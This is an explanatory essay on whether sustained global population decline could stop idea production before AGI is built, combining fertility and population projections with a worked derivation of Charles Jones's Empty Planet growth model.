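# Could population decline halt technological progress before AGI is built?

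## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work of skilled humans, including research. Forecasts of its arrival usually depend on computing power, algorithms and money, but some economists have worried about the supply of people. Birth rates have fallen across most of the world, and according to the MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), the United Nations expects world population to be in sustained decline by the second half of this century, for the first time since the plague of the 1300s. In the standard theory of economic growth, new technology comes from people who look for it, so if the population keeps shrinking, the flow of new ideas should shrink too, and progress might stop before anyone has built AGI.

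Written out in full, the argument has five links:

1. Fertility stays below the level that keeps a population constant.
2. World population falls, and goes on falling.
3. Research effort falls with it, because fewer people are there to do research.
4. The production of new ideas fades.
5. The stock of ideas levels off short of what building AGI would take.

All five claims have to be true for the argument to work. Those about fertility and population belong to demography, and those about research and ideas belong to growth theory, where the central figure is the Stanford economist Charles Jones. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) shows that in the standard models, knowledge and living standards approach a ceiling when population declines at a steady rate. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. Someone could accept it and still reject the conclusion about AGI, because his model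 doesn't include AGI and the ceiling could be well above the level of knowledge needed to build it.

### Fertility and the replacement line

Demographers summarise birth rates in the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. It describes birth rates at one point in time and is a poor forecast of later ones. A figure for 2020 assumes that women who were 20 that year will, at 30, have children at the rate 30-year-olds did in 2020, as the philosopher William MacAskill explains in the End Notes to *What We Owe The Future*.

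Replacement fertility is the rate that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. In rich countries it is about 2.1 births per woman. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the worldwide figure is nearer 2.2, because death rates are higher in poor countries. *Human Extinction* (2025) lists 2.2, 2.25 and 2.29 as current estimates of the world's actual fertility rate. These estimates put the world at or very near replacement, but many countries keep incomplete birth records, so the data can't establish whether it is above or below.

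Whether fertility is above or below replacement, about two children per woman, makes an enormous difference to a population, even though two is not a special number for a couple deciding whether to have another child. Jones told Gilson (2022), in *Baby Bust*, that a population grows forever if its fertility rate is slightly above replacement and shrinks forever if it is slightly below. A population with many young people can keep growing for some time after its fertility has dropped. But as the economist Kevin Kuruc (2026) stresses, each generation is smaller than the last as long as fertility stays below replacement.

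### Why the number of people matters

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them leaves less for everyone else, but ideas are not. In the GovAI webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Jones contrasted an apple, which only one person can eat, with the fundamental theorem of calculus, which a billion people can use without using it up. The economist Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for working out how this difference affects growth.

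Jones gave a simple version of the argument in *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 San Francisco Fed talk. A computer makes one worker more productive, and doing the same for a million workers takes a million computers. One new idea, such as the design of a solar panel, can make all million more productive. A person's living standard therefore depends on the number of computers per person and the total number of ideas. Ideas come from researchers, inventors and entrepreneurs, so the total depends on how many people are looking for them. Income per person then depends on the number of people. Jones concedes that this conclusion is less intuitive than the steps leading to it.

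A smaller population would, for a time, have more of everything else per person. But machines and buildings wear out at perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year or more, while Jones puts plausible rates of population decline at 1 per cent or less. At those rates, capital per worker levels off instead of rising forever, so sustained growth still has to come from ideas.

The historical evidence for the link between population and ideas is suggestive but thin. The economist Michael Kremer compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Tasmania's small population lost technologies over thousands of years, and the even smaller population of Flinders Island died out. In his notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill cautions that the regions did not start out equal, since Mesopotamia already had agriculture and the others did not. Kremer thought that outright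 loss of knowledge mattered little for the world as a whole.

The idea stock means all useful knowledge discovered so far, measured by its effect on productivity. Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually infer the stock from total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. TFP also reflects how well firms and markets work, so a country could raise it by running its ports better without getting any closer to AGI. The "AGI threshold" is the level of the idea stock or of cumulative research at which AGI becomes buildable. Because AGI presumably depends on a much narrower set of ideas about computing and learning, the threshold is a simplification, and nobody has measured where it lies.

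In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that countries with lower birth rates had more labour-saving patents and faster TFP growth. They argue that a scarcity of young workers pushes technology towards saving labour. This is a serious objection to the view that ageing countries will stagnate first. It is a weaker objection to the claim about the whole world, because a country with few births can still use ideas from everywhere else. Jones notes that the combined population of all idea-creating countries is what matters in the long run. Comparisons between countries cannot show what happens when that total shrinks.

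### AGI as the goal and the way out

Research effort is the quality-adjusted amount of research done in a year by people or machines. Older work could leave out the machines. Brink Lindsey, an essayist at the Niskanen Center think tank, describes the history of American research effort by counting full-time workers in research and development. That count is incomplete once software does part of the research.

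Population decline might prevent AGI from being built, but if AGI were built, the decline would no longer matter to progress. If machines could do all or most of the work of discovery, Lindsey writes, people could "manufacture as many researchers as wanted". MacAskill likewise reasons that a stagnating world cannot have AGI yet, "since if we had AGI, we wouldn’t be stagnating".

So the prospect of AGI does not answer the worry, because the question is whether AGI will come in time. Until it does, any help from machines has to come from weaker AI, which does some research tasks and leaves the rest to people. Such help already exists. In his talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones described giving OpenAI's o1 Pro model a growth-theory problem that had taken him a couple of hours that morning. The model produced the right answer in five minutes, though it has made mistakes on other problems since.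 It is harder to say how many missing researchers such tools could replace, because the tasks that still need people can hold up all the others.

Developments unrelated to AI could also keep progress from halting. Longer lives, artificial wombs, or the spread of groups that have many children could bring the population back up. These would break the chain at its first two links, whereas AI would break it at the third.

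### Slower progress, a long pause and a permanent halt

Writers on this subject use words like "stall" and "stagnation" for outcomes that differ a great deal in what they imply for AGI.

The mildest outcome is slower progress. Suppose world population falls to two billion and stays there. In Jones's model, those two billion people keep having new ideas every year, so the stock of ideas rises without limit, though at an ever slower rate. It eventually passes any finite threshold, so AGI would still arrive, but late, perhaps very late. Romer's model allows an exception. In a very small population, the market for a new idea might be too small to repay the research, and research would stop.

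A pause of centuries would be worse. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson expects innovation to "grind to a halt" and to restart only well after fertility rises again, plausibly many centuries later. MacAskill also expects a restart, because cultures change over thousands of years and one of them would eventually start growing again. He sees no quick economic reward that would speed this up, since a country that raised its birth rate would wait hundreds of years to get richer from the extra ideas. On either account, a pause would delay AGI but not rule it out.

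Only a permanent halt would prevent AGI from ever arriving, and that would require the population to keep shrinking until nobody was left to do research. Continued decline differs from a small but stable population because it limits the total number of ideas that future generations can contribute. Suppose each person has one idea in a lifetime and each generation is half the size of the one before, which is roughly what a fertility rate of one child per woman would produce. The next generation would have half as many ideas as the present one, the generation after that a quarter, and so on. All future generations together would have only as many ideas as the present generation.

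This arithmetic also settles an exchange under an earlier post of Hanson's, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. A commenter objected that having fewer people would slow innovation but not stop it as long as anyone was around. That is right if the population eventually stops shrinking, but wrong if it never does. Hanson's wording shifts between the two cases. In the earlier post he writes that solutions not found before the decline "will probably never be found", while in the later one he treats the stoppage as a pause.

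A pause could still become permanent. MacAskill counts the risk of catastrophe during a long stagnation as additional to the risks humanity would face anyway, so the world might not survive until its population recovered. Knowledge could also decay. Jones leaves this out of his main model, in which living standards level off and never fall, but he notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, a shrinking population would grow poorer. The world would then get further from being able to build AGI during the pause.

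### Where the argument came from

The debate started with a popular book, *Empty Planet* (2019), in which the pollster Darrell Bricker and the journalist John Ibbitson disputed the United Nations projection of 11.2 billion people by 2100. According to *Publishers Weekly*'s review, they cited demographers who expected the population to peak at 9 billion around 2060 and fall to 7 billion by the end of the century. Their contribution was the idea that world population might decline instead of stabilising.

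Jones had held the conventional view that the world's population would level off at 8 or 10 billion. The book prompted him to put a shrinking population into the standard growth models. Jones (2020), the working-paper version of *The End of Economic Growth?*, brought the Empty Planet result into economics. The GovAI webinar then covered it alongside work on the opposite possibility, that AI would cause explosive growth. Jones wrote in the published paper that its results are "not a forecast", and he told Gilson that by his calibration the slowdown was "not right around the corner".

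In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill treated stagnation as a question about humanity's long-term prospects and weighed the chance that AGI would come first. Geruso and Spears (2023) made the demographic case to the same audience, pointing out that humanity will shrink, even without a plague or apocalypse, if today's normal birth rates continue for a few centuries. In posts also from 2023, Hanson argued that we have at most about a century's worth of further innovation in which to reach human-level AI.

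80,000 Hours, which interviewed MacAskill about the prospect of AI compressing a century of change into a decade, says his work is now much more focused on AGI. Demographers have also become more pessimistic. In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, and that no economic force pushes the fertility rate back up to 2.1 births per woman. In their closing remarks, which Sawyer (2026) reproduces in *New Paper*, they acknowledge that AI, or a shift in which groups make up the population, could change this.

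## How far population could fall and whether it would recover

Today's low fertility is enough to make the world's population shrink for a while. For research to stop permanently, fertility would have to stay below replacement for many generations, in every country and every lasting subculture. Projections rest on less evidence the further ahead they go. Most of the adults of 2050 are already alive, so demographers can predict a good deal about that year's population, but they can do little more for 2300 than calculate what follows from an assumed birth rate.

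### From birth rates to population size

Without migration, the size of each generation relative to the previous one is the fertility rate divided by the replacement rate. Replacement is a little above two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can have children, as Fernández-Villaverde told the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. If every girl survived, replacement would be 2.05. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* puts the worldwide figure at 2.21, because only 94 per cent of girls reach reproductive age and some countries have a larger surplus of boys.

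A logarithm turns the ratio between generations into a yearly rate:

yearly rate of decline = ln(replacement rate ÷ fertility rate) ÷ years per generation

If replacement fertility is 2.05 and generations are 30 years apart, a fertility rate of 1.56, close to that of the United States, makes each generation 24 per cent smaller than the last. The population shrinks by about 0.9 per cent a year, and 40 per cent of it is left after a century (37 per cent if replacement is 2.1). At a rate of 0.75, close to South Korea's, each generation is little more than a third the size of the last. The population then shrinks by about 3.35 per cent a year, and only 3.5 per cent of it is left after a century. Today's world population of 8.2 billion would fall after a century to 3.3 billion at the American rate and to fewer than 300 million at the Korean one.

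Actual countries depart from this arithmetic, sometimes by a lot. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) reports the UN's projections to 2100. China, with a fertility rate of 1.02, is projected to fall from 1.42 billion people to 639 million. But Western Europe, with a rate of 1.54, would lose only 7 per cent of its population, and the United States, with a rate of 1.57, would grow by 22 per cent because of immigration and longer lives. The world as a whole has no immigration, so the arithmetic applies to it more directly, after a delay.

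The delay comes from population momentum, the tendency of a population to keep growing for decades after its fertility drops below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde gives the example of a couple who have one child while all four of their own parents are alive. The couple have not replaced themselves, but their family has grown and will shrink only when the grandparents die. Similarly, the large generation of women born worldwide in the 1980s and 1990s had their children in the 2010s, when the generations reaching old age were much smaller. Births therefore still outnumber deaths, even though the number of children has been falling since about 2012.

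Population momentum can also prolong a decline. After decades of low fertility there are few young women, so the population keeps shrinking for some time even if each of them has enough children to replace herself. Benzell and his co-authors extended the UN's projection by assuming that the number of births in every country stays constant from 2100. World population still declined until at least 2150.

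### Why the projections differ by thirty years

The UN's central projection, the medium variant, has world population rising to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slipping to 10.2 billion by 2100 (Scoop, *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*, 2024). The UN Population Division still lists the 2024 revision as its current edition. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Terra Incognita*, forecasting a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris.

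Most of the gap comes from disagreement over when world fertility falls below replacement. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) reports a projected drop below 2.1 around 2050. Fernández-Villaverde thinks the world fell below its replacement rate in 2023, give or take a year. Either way, population peaks about three decades later, which is roughly the lag that population momentum would produce.

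The two sides disagree about present births as well as future ones. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that 37 countries had recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. UN demographers had predicted 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000. The UN expects fertility to rise later in the century in some countries where it is now very low, while Fernández-Villaverde expects world fertility to keep falling for another 20 to 30 years. Much depends on Africa, where women still have 4.1 children on average, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*. National rates there range from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0 in Chad. Sub-Saharan Africa also has some of the poorest birth records.

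Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that his forecast and the UN's low-fertility scenario "are on top of each other". He attributes the UN's higher central figure to institutional pride, since the organisation spent decades warning of overpopulation. That explanation is speculative, but his forecast doesn't depend on it. The UN has also been cutting its projections, and its figure for 2100 fell by 8.9 per cent between the 2017 and 2024 revisions. A forecaster who keeps having to revise in the same direction will probably do so again, so a peak well before the 2080s looks more likely than the UN's central figure suggests.

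Both forecasts, though, imply that a shortage of people won't stop AGI research in the next few decades. The IMF projects a 2050 population of between 8.9 billion and more than 10 billion, and even the low end is above today's population. Crooked Timber's *Are pro-natalists living on the same planet?* (2025) adds that unless fertility falls far more drastically, the world will have more people in 2100 than it had in 2000. On that projection, a shortage of people could not stop research before the end of this century.

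### Whether low fertility lasts

The yearly fertility rate drops when women postpone births, even if they end up with just as many children. In an example from *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, a woman has her second child at 34 instead of 27. This lowers the rate in one year and raises it in another, but her family is the same size. Geruso and Spears (2026) avoid this problem in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* by using completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same year have over their lives.

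Completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 children per woman in 24 of the countries in the Human Fertility Database, and no later cohort in any of them has returned to 2.1. Geruso and Spears find no significant episodes of rising fertility apart from the baby boom after the Second World War.

Governments have tried to raise birth rates. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get. Its yearly fertility rate rose briefly, but the number of children women had over their lifetimes didn't change. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, after its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. Hanson, in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on Overcoming Bias, thinks that large enough payments to parents would work and that governments could borrow the money. The failure of smaller programmes doesn't show that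 he is wrong. But he doubts that the world's elites would ever accept the cultural changes needed, such as earlier marriage and shorter schooling.

Helping childless people have children would not be enough either. Between the cohorts of 1956 and 1976, childlessness accounted for only 37 per cent of the fall in completed fertility, and the rest came from parents having fewer children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick point out that, because women have whole numbers of children, a cohort's average can fall from 1.8 to 1.3 when a modest number of women have one child instead of two, or none instead of one.

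They also tested whether fertility is falling because of a single worldwide cause. Using data on 236 countries since 1950, they fitted a statistical model that splits each country's fertility into a component common to all countries and a trend of its own. The common component peaked in 1978. The national trends are what push fertility down today, and 219 of them are negative and none is levelling off. A decline caused by one global shock might reverse everywhere once the shock had passed. Separate declines in 219 countries make that hard to believe, although a model of past trends can't show where they will end.

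Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also don't claim to know why fertility has fallen. They reject the usual explanations and conjecture that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Their best guess is that fertility will rebound only slightly, as women have the births they postponed. They expect it to settle near 1 child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in Northern Europe, with only very religious societies sustaining 1.8. These forecasts are very uncertain. Fernández-Villaverde says that in 2001 he would have predicted a rate of 1.7 or 1.8 for Colombia in 2026, and the actual figure is 1.1.

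This evidence makes a return to replacement fertility unlikely this century, but it is much weaker evidence about later centuries. A cohort's completed fertility is known only when its women reach their mid-forties, so the most recent cohorts in the record were born around 1980, and most of these countries have been below 1.9 for only a generation or two. The countries also trade with and imitate one another, so they are much less informative than 24 independent trials. Geruso and Spears conclude that persistent low fertility is "a likely future" over a long horizon. That seems fair for the next century or two, but the absence of rebounds so far is weak evidence that fertility would stay low for a thousand years.

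### The centuries after 2100

Few demographers project past 2100. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) follows the UN's central projection to 2100, then assumes that fertility in every country moves gradually towards a common level. In some scenarios fertility stays at that level, and in others it later recovers.

Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), has projected population to 2300 under a different set of scenarios. In his central scenario, long-run fertility is 1.75 children per woman and the population falls by 58 per cent between 2100 and 2300, according to IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026).

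| Projection | Long-run fertility | Peak | Later population |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN medium variant (2024) | No projection after 2100 | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion in 2100 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | Well below replacement | About 9 billion, around 2056 | Falling, "first slowly, then fast" |
| IIASA, central case | 1.75 | Around 2080 | 4.2 billion in 2300 |
| Spears and colleagues, Europe's current rate | 1.5 | 2080s | 1 billion around 2400 |
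| Spears and colleagues, East Asia's current rate | 1.2 | 2080s | 1 billion around 2340 |

KC's other scenarios range from about 1 billion people in 2300 to more than 15 billion. His highest figure for 2300 is 16 times his lowest, compared with 1.6 times in 2100. The gap widens because small differences in fertility compound, and nobody knows which long-run rate to assume. Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, whom Spears and his co-authors cite, put the chance that world fertility is below replacement at 90 per cent for both 2250 and 2300. This is the closest available figure to a probability for the second link in the argument, but it deserves caution because no forecaster has data on a world whose population has been shrinking for two hundred years.

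Spears and colleagues calculate that if population never recovers, about 30 billion more people will be born, compared with 120 billion so far. The stagnation argument depends on the total of future births being finite, but 30 billion is still nearly four times the number of people now alive.

If fertility did return to replacement, the date of its return would permanently determine the size of the population. A recovery that began in 2125 would leave about 8 billion people. One that began in 2175 could leave only 2 to 4 billion if fertility had been very low in the meantime. When Spears and his co-authors assumed a rate of 1.66 before the recovery, each additional 30 years of delay reduced the eventual population by about 19 per cent. Even a population of 2 billion would delay AGI without ruling it out, since a stable population keeps adding to the stock of ideas.

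### Groups that keep having children

Even if the world's average fertility stays low for a long time, some groups have far more children than average. Hanson expects the pause in innovation to begin in about 40 years, and the population to recover eventually through "insular high-fertility subcultures" such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. He compares them to the Christians who came to dominate a declining Roman Empire.

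A small group with high fertility could become a large part of the world's population within a few centuries. If a group of one million people averaged about four children per woman, with generations 25 years apart, it would double every generation and reach a billion after 250 years. The whole world would have that many people in 2340 if global fertility settled at East Asia's current rate.

A more general version of the argument doesn't rely on particular sects. If people inherit a tendency to have large families, through genes or upbringing, then people with that tendency make up a growing share of each generation, and average fertility should rise. Jason Collins and Lionel Page published a model of this kind in 2019, in which each generation's fertility depends only on the previous generation's.

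People from larger families tend to have more children themselves, but the link is weak. According to *The Biodemography of Fertility*, the statistician Ronald Fisher studied about 2,000 British aristocrats and found a correlation of 0.20 between how many children parents had and how many their children had. He concluded that genes explained 40 per cent of the variation, an overestimate because relatives share an environment as well as genes. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France the link weakened by half between people born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s, although most studies of other rich countries have found it stable or growing.

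Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that inheritance does not guarantee a recovery. They point out that the model of Collins and Page implies steadily rising fertility in developed countries, where fertility has in fact fallen for half a century. In their own model there are two types of people, and only some children of high-fertility parents grow up to have large families themselves. Call the number of daughters per high-fertility woman F, and the share of those daughters who keep their mother's type p. If nobody converts from the low-fertility type, the size of the group after t generations is

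N(t) = (p × F)^t × N(0)

The group grows if p × F is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. In the example of one million people, F is about 2. If three-quarters of the children stay, the group reaches 58 million after 250 years instead of a billion, and if half stay, it doesn't grow.

Arenberg et al. give an example in which the whole population declines even though some people switch to the high-fertility type. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, 80 per cent of whom keep the type, while low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to the high-fertility type. These numbers imply a long-run decline of only about 1.3 per cent per generation, so slightly better retention would turn it into growth. The high-fertility women in the example also have only about two and a half children each. In a group whose women had six, retention would have to fall to about a third before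 the group stopped growing. Departures alone are therefore unlikely to stop the most fertile groups from growing.

Falling birth rates within high-fertility groups could prevent a recovery. Arenberg and colleagues used surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which together have nearly 45 per cent of the world's people, to compare the average number of children that successive cohorts of women had by age 30. The number fell in all but two countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, and found a decline in every group. In the United States, completed fertility fell by about 20 per cent between the cohorts of the 1940s and the 1970s among both religious and non-religious women.

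This is good evidence against expecting broad religious or regional populations to resist the fall in fertility. It is weaker evidence about Hanson's groups, because churchgoing Americans send their children to ordinary schools and watch the same television as everyone else, while the Amish deliberately keep out much of the surrounding culture. Hanson grants that lasting groups of this kind are rare. But population would decline permanently only if every such group eventually stopped having large families or had too many children leave, and no new group ever replaced them. That seems unlikely over a thousand years, and it is the main reason to think a long decline is much more probable than an endless one.

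### Longer lives

Longer lives would do little to prevent population decline. Spears and colleagues assumed that life expectancy would eventually reach 100 everywhere, and raising that to 120 hardly changed their population projections. The extra years come mostly after childbearing age, so they increase the number of people alive at any one time, but each generation is still smaller than the last by the same proportion.

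Only a much more radical change would break the pattern. If people stopped dying of old age, even a low birth rate might be enough to replace those who died of other causes. Women who stayed fertile for many more decades might also have more children. Longer careers would mean more research from each person, even if the population still fell. But somebody would have to invent such treatments in time. Hanson gives strong longevity only an "off chance" of arriving before his innovation pause, the same phrase he uses for human-level AI.

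### Whether research would start again

Research might not recover even if the population does. Hanson predicts that the groups that come to make up most of the population "will likely discard many values and innovations that we now hold dear". There is some logic to this, since research as it exists now depends on long schooling, mobile careers and openness to outside ideas, which are among the things that plausibly keep families small. A group that adopted them might see its birth rate fall, or lose its children to the wider society. The groups still growing after several centuries would then be those that had avoided them. During a pause in technological progress, these groups would lose little by doing so, since there would be few new inventions to miss.

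However, Hanson does not consider the people who leave these groups. Suppose that women in an insular group have four children each, that a quarter of those children leave, and that the leavers and their descendants average only 1.2 children. In the model of Arenberg and colleagues, the population outside the group would settle at a little over a third of the total and grow as fast as the group itself, despite its low fertility. Those people could run universities. Fewer people would leave if the groups got better at keeping their children, as the most successful ones presumably would, but the flow would stop only if the groups kept almost all of them.

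Hanson's Roman comparison is also consistent with a better outcome than his, since Christian Europe eventually produced modern science, though it took more than a thousand years. Progress could restart faster after a future decline if libraries and working machines survived, because people would relearn much of what they needed instead of discovering it. But it might never restart, and Spears and Geruso (2023) warn in *With a Whimper* that a small enough population could be wiped out by a threat that a larger one would survive.

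## Why idea production fades in growth models with a shrinking population

If the world's population did keep falling, its future technology would depend on how people turn into ideas. Jones models this with three equations, one of which describes output:

Y = A^σ × N

Y is the world's yearly output, A is the idea stock and N is the number of people. The exponent σ sets how much a larger idea stock raises output. Jones sets σ to 1, which amounts to measuring the idea stock by its effect on TFP. Output per person then equals A, so living standards rise only when the idea stock grows.

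New ideas come from the idea production function:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the yearly growth rate of the idea stock, and the constant α is the general efficiency of research. The exponent λ sets how much the number of new ideas rises with the number of people. Doubling the number of people doubles the number of new ideas if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ is 0.75, because some people make the same discoveries. The exponent β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, the same number of people can make the idea stock grow only an eighth as fast once it has doubled.

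Finally, the population starts at N₀ and shrinks at a steady yearly rate η:

N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

The model has no separate research sector, and everyone has ideas while working. The results would be the same if a fixed share of people did research, though a rising share could temporarily offset a falling population.

### Deriving the ceiling

The derivation is easiest when β is 0 and λ is 1, so that ideas get no harder to find. Economists call this the fully endogenous case, and it is a simplified version of Romer's model. A constant population would then make the idea stock grow at a constant rate forever. But if the population shrinks, the growth rate shrinks in proportion. Write g for today's growth rate. After t years the growth rate is g × e^(−ηt), and adding up all the growth between now and then gives

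ln A(t) = ln A₀ + (g ÷ η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

As the years pass, e^(−ηt) goes to zero and the idea stock approaches a ceiling:

A* = A₀ × e^(g/η)

Growth never quite stops in this model, but the total amount of growth still to come is finite.

In the semi-endogenous case β is above zero, so the idea stock itself slows growth down. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A^β brings the idea stock over to the left:

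A^(β−1) × (dA/dt) = α × N₀^λ × e^(−ληt)

The left side is now the rate of change of A^β ÷ β, and the right side depends only on time. Adding up both sides from today to year t, and again writing g for today's growth rate, gives

A(t) = A₀ × [1 + (βg ÷ λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

and the ceiling is

A* = A₀ × (1 + βg ÷ λη)^(1/β)

A^β rises in proportion to the amount of research people do. If λ is 1 and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of research at today's rate. The ceiling is therefore the level that a constant population would reach in 100 years.

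The constant population would keep adding ideas beyond that point, though. With β at 3 and growth starting at 1 per cent a year, the idea stock would double after 233 years and quadruple after 2,100. Growth would slow to about 0.03 per cent a year after 1,000 years, but the idea stock would have no upper limit. If the population grew forever, the idea stock would eventually grow at a steady rate of λ ÷ β times the rate of population growth. Jones calls this the Expanding Cosmos.

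### How fast ideas get harder to find

Ideas might get harder to find if research works by trial and error. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) discusses a model by the economist Samuel Kortum in which ideas are random draws and only the best one so far matters. After 100 draws, the chance that the next one beats all the others is about 1 in 100, and after 1,000 draws it is about 1 in 1,000. For the same reason, record temperatures get rarer the longer a weather station has been running.

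The estimates of β come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares growth with the number of researchers producing it. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. The industry kept up this pace for decades, but it eventually needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

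Such figures can be used to estimate β roughly, because N^λ has to rise as fast as A^β for growth to stay constant. The number of chip researchers grew by about 7 per cent a year and chip density by about 35 per cent, so β is about 0.2 if λ is 1. Jones calibrates his model with much higher values from the same research, with β at about 3 if λ is 1 and about 2 if λ is 0.75. Part of the difference comes from the units, because doubling the productivity of a whole economy is a far bigger achievement than doubling the density of a chip. Still, if the ideas needed for AGI behave more like chip design than like the economy as a whole, their ceiling could be much further above the present level.

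"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" looks at single products because figures for the whole economy can mislead. If the number of product lines grows as fast as the number of researchers, each line has as many researchers as before. If each line also improves as fast as before, research within it is just as productive, even though the figures for the whole economy can show a decline. Jones says he and his co-authors wrote the paper to answer this objection. They found falling research productivity in crop yields, medicine and publicly traded firms as well as in chips. The blog Nintil points to a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020), who applied the same method outside the United States and found similar results.

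*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious challenge to these estimates. It objects that Bloom and his co-authors observed research and growth but never ideas, and attributed the widening gap between the first two to β. Growth also depends on regulation, competition and much else, so it could lag behind research even if researchers were finding ideas as easily as ever.

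Fort and her co-authors therefore counted patents, linking US patent records to census data on all American firms with employees. They found that patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. This ratio fell among publicly traded firms, but these account for a shrinking share of American patents. When the same firm raised its research spending by 10 per cent, it could expect about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by the 2010s.

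Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, as Fort and her co-authors acknowledge. Firms might simply have started to patent smaller inventions. If so, patents should predict a firm's growth less well than they once did, but Fort and her co-authors found that growth in a firm's patents predicts its productivity growth at least as well as before. Only the part of growth that a firm's own patents don't explain has weakened. One possible explanation they give is that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. That would be bad for the idea stock, which is supposed to contain the knowledge that everyone can use.

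This evidence makes a β of 3 look less certain, but a lower β would only raise the ceiling, not remove it. In Romer's model, each researcher finds more ideas as the stock of ideas grows. This fits the patent data well, but growth still ends when the population shrinks.

### How high the ceiling is and how soon it comes

Suppose TFP is growing by 1 per cent a year when the population starts to fall by 1 per cent a year. With β at 3 and λ at 1, the ceiling formula gives (1 + 3)^(1/3), or about 1.6, so income per person ends up about 60 per cent above today's. With β at 2 and λ at 0.75, it ends up about 90 per cent above. In the fully endogenous case, it rises by a factor of e, or about 170 per cent.

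Jones also reports half-lives, the time the idea stock takes to get halfway from its present level to the ceiling. He gives 85 to 133 years for the semi-endogenous case and around 250 for the fully endogenous one. These figures are too long for a population that falls by 1 per cent a year. His footnote 3 only refers the reader to the appendix, where the formula gives 49 to 73 years and 97 years, respectively, at that rate. The printed figures match a decline of 0.5 per cent a year, the rate he uses later in the paper, so he probably used that rate to calculate them.

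The table gives the ceiling and the half-life for three rates of decline. The fastest is the rate at which the world's population would eventually shrink if every country had South Korea's fertility.

| Yearly population decline | β = 3, λ = 1 | β = 2, λ = 0.75 | β = 0, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% above today, 86 years | 152% above, 133 years | 639% above, 252 years |
| 1% | 59% above, 49 years | 91% above, 73 years | 172% above, 97 years |
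| 3.35% | 24% above, 18 years | 34% above, 25 years | 35% above, 23 years |

Growth would slow a great deal even without population decline, so the half-lives make the decline look more urgent than it is. With β at 3 again, the growth rate would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.28 per cent after 50 years of population decline at 1 per cent a year. With a constant population, it would still fall to 0.4 per cent, because ideas become harder to find. The idea stock would be 30 per cent larger than today with the shrinking population and 36 per cent larger with the constant one, a gap that would become large only over centuries.

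All of these numbers are based on the assumption that the population never stops shrinking and nothing else changes. Jones calls the result "a study of one force", not a prediction.

### Why waiting too long could make the decline permanent

In a second version of the model, the rate of population decline depends on how people divide their time between working and raising children. People have children because they love them, but ignore the ideas those children might contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. Jones sets the model's parameters so that, without intervention, people spend an eighth of their time raising children and the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year.

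He then works out what an ideal planner who cares about the same things as the parents, but also counts the value of the ideas, would do. There are two stable outcomes. In the Expanding Cosmos, people spend 46 per cent of their time on children, the population grows by 1.16 per cent a year and income per person grows by 0.43 per cent a year. In the other, the Empty Planet, the planner lets the population shrink as fast as the parents would have.

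Which of the two outcomes follows depends on how fast TFP is still growing when the planner takes over. If it is growing at 1 per cent a year, or even 0.25 per cent, the planner raises the birth rate and the economy ends up in the Expanding Cosmos. Below about 0.1 per cent, the planner no longer finds this worthwhile, because the idea stock is so large relative to the population that one more person's ideas would add almost nothing to it. The planner still lets the population grow a little at first, but too slowly to revive research. The population then begins a permanent decline, after which income rises by only another 31 per cent.

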